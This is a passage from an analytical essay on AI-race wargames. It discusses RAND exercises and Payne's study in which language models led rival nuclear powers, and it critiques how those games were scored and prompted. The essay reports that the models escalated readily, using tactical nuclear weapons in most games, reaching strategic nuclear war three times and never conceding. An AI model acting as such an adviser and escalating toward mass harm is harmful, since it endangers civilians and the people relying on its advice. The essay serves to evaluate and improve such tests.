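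Participants often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies access to classified data. Those who worried most about AI safety were willing to give up part of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Because all the participants were advising the US government, nobody acted out how the Chinese government would respond to either approach.

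The most practical finding was that participants had to judge two technical claims in a hurry: whether China could reach AGI in 12 months, and whether the American company had already done so. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly, which would be useful in many situations, including if China's programme turned out to be a bluff. RAND's Girven says the exercises are meant for preparedness, not prediction. In the same spirit, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes capabilities for the government to develop, such as early warning of biological threats.

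### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models lead two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have much stronger successors. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, every model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw a description of each action but not its numerical value.

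| Type of action | Number of options | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions, up to complete surrender | 8 | −95 to −5 |
| Return to positions before the crisis | 1 | 0 |
| Diplomatic and economic pressure, conventional war | 11 | 3 to 100 |
| Nuclear warnings and threats, then a limited strike | 5 | 125 to 450 |
| Wider nuclear strikes and threats to destroy cities | 4 | 575 to 950 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 |

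At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Models reached strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and a random accident in the simulation raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

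Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one, and the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of these differences from that of the deadlines.

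The scoring rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities earned little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a further incentive to use one. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not reduce a player's score. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that escalation was rewarded even without knowing the numbers used in scoring.

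Different models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules do not fully explain the results. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear warning. Payne also cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

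### A closing window in the instructions

In some of the games, one model played a rising power and the other a declining one. Payne reports that preventive reasoning appeared in all of these games, which at first sight strongly supports the theory of preventive war.

But the instructions had told the rising power that its chance might not return. Claude Sonnet 4 explained its first move in that role by writing that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". The scenario texts in Payne's appendix do not include that statement, so it presumably came from another part of the instructions. They do tell the rising power that this is its "moment to challenge the established order", and warn the declining one that backing down will bring challenges around the world. The 100% figure therefore shows that the models could reason from a closing window of opportunity when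 given one, but not that they would have noticed one unprompted. It is even weaker evidence about human leaders.

The instructions also make the games a poor test of the theory. In Powell's account, the declining power is the one with a reason to hurry. The instructions gave both sides that reason, because a rising power that believes its opportunity may never return is in much the same position as a declining one.

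There were also few such games, at most six, because all of them were among the nine without deadlines and at least three of those nine used the scenario about allies. Even if the instructions had been neutral, six out of six would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 61%.

A fairer test would not mention a closing window. The military figures shown to the models each turn could gradually move in one side's favour in half of the games and stay level in the rest. If the models made preventive arguments mainly when the figures moved, they would be responding to the shift itself.

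### Why the frequencies are not probabilities

Cold War history shows how misleading a simulation's frequencies can be. If the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba had each carried a 95% chance of nuclear use, as in Payne's games, the chance of all three passing without it would have been about 1 in 8,000. Payne rightly notes that luck may partly explain the long absence of nuclear war, but it is a poor explanation for an outcome that improbable.

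An exercise also begins in a situation that may never arise. Suppose real runners-up would attack 30% of the time if they saw that a rival was about to deploy transformative AI. If the chance of events reaching that point were only 10%, the overall chance of such an attack would be 3%. More games might improve the estimate of 30% if the players resembled real leaders. But they could not be used to estimate the 10%, because the designer puts every team into the race before play begins.

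In Aschenbrenner's essays, *AI 2027* and most of the Intelligence Rising games, rivalry starts early and the largest shifts in power come late. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods are not independent. About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, and Pavel and colleagues cite both it and Aschenbrenner's essays as earlier scenarios. The language models used in simulated crises had learned from human writing, including a large literature on Cold War strategy.

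These methods are much better at finding paths that people have overlooked. In Intelligence Rising, several teams often reached transformative AI in the same final turn, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome for everyone. People debating who will win the race seldom consider such a tie. American elections also disrupted agreements that earlier players had spent years of game time building. Payne's games suggest that anyone testing an AI adviser for a military should try it with and without a deadline, since a model that seems cautious in one case may be aggressive in the other.

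Organisers can also test how much a piece of advice depends on one assumption by changing that assumption and playing the game again. For example, RAND could replace the Chinese AGI programme in Two Moonshots with a programme to spread AI through factories, which would be closer to China's actual policy. If participants still recommended a sprint, they would be reacting to the rivalry more than to the prospect of AGI. Neither set of runs could show how likely a sprint is, but comparing them would help explain why participants recommend one.
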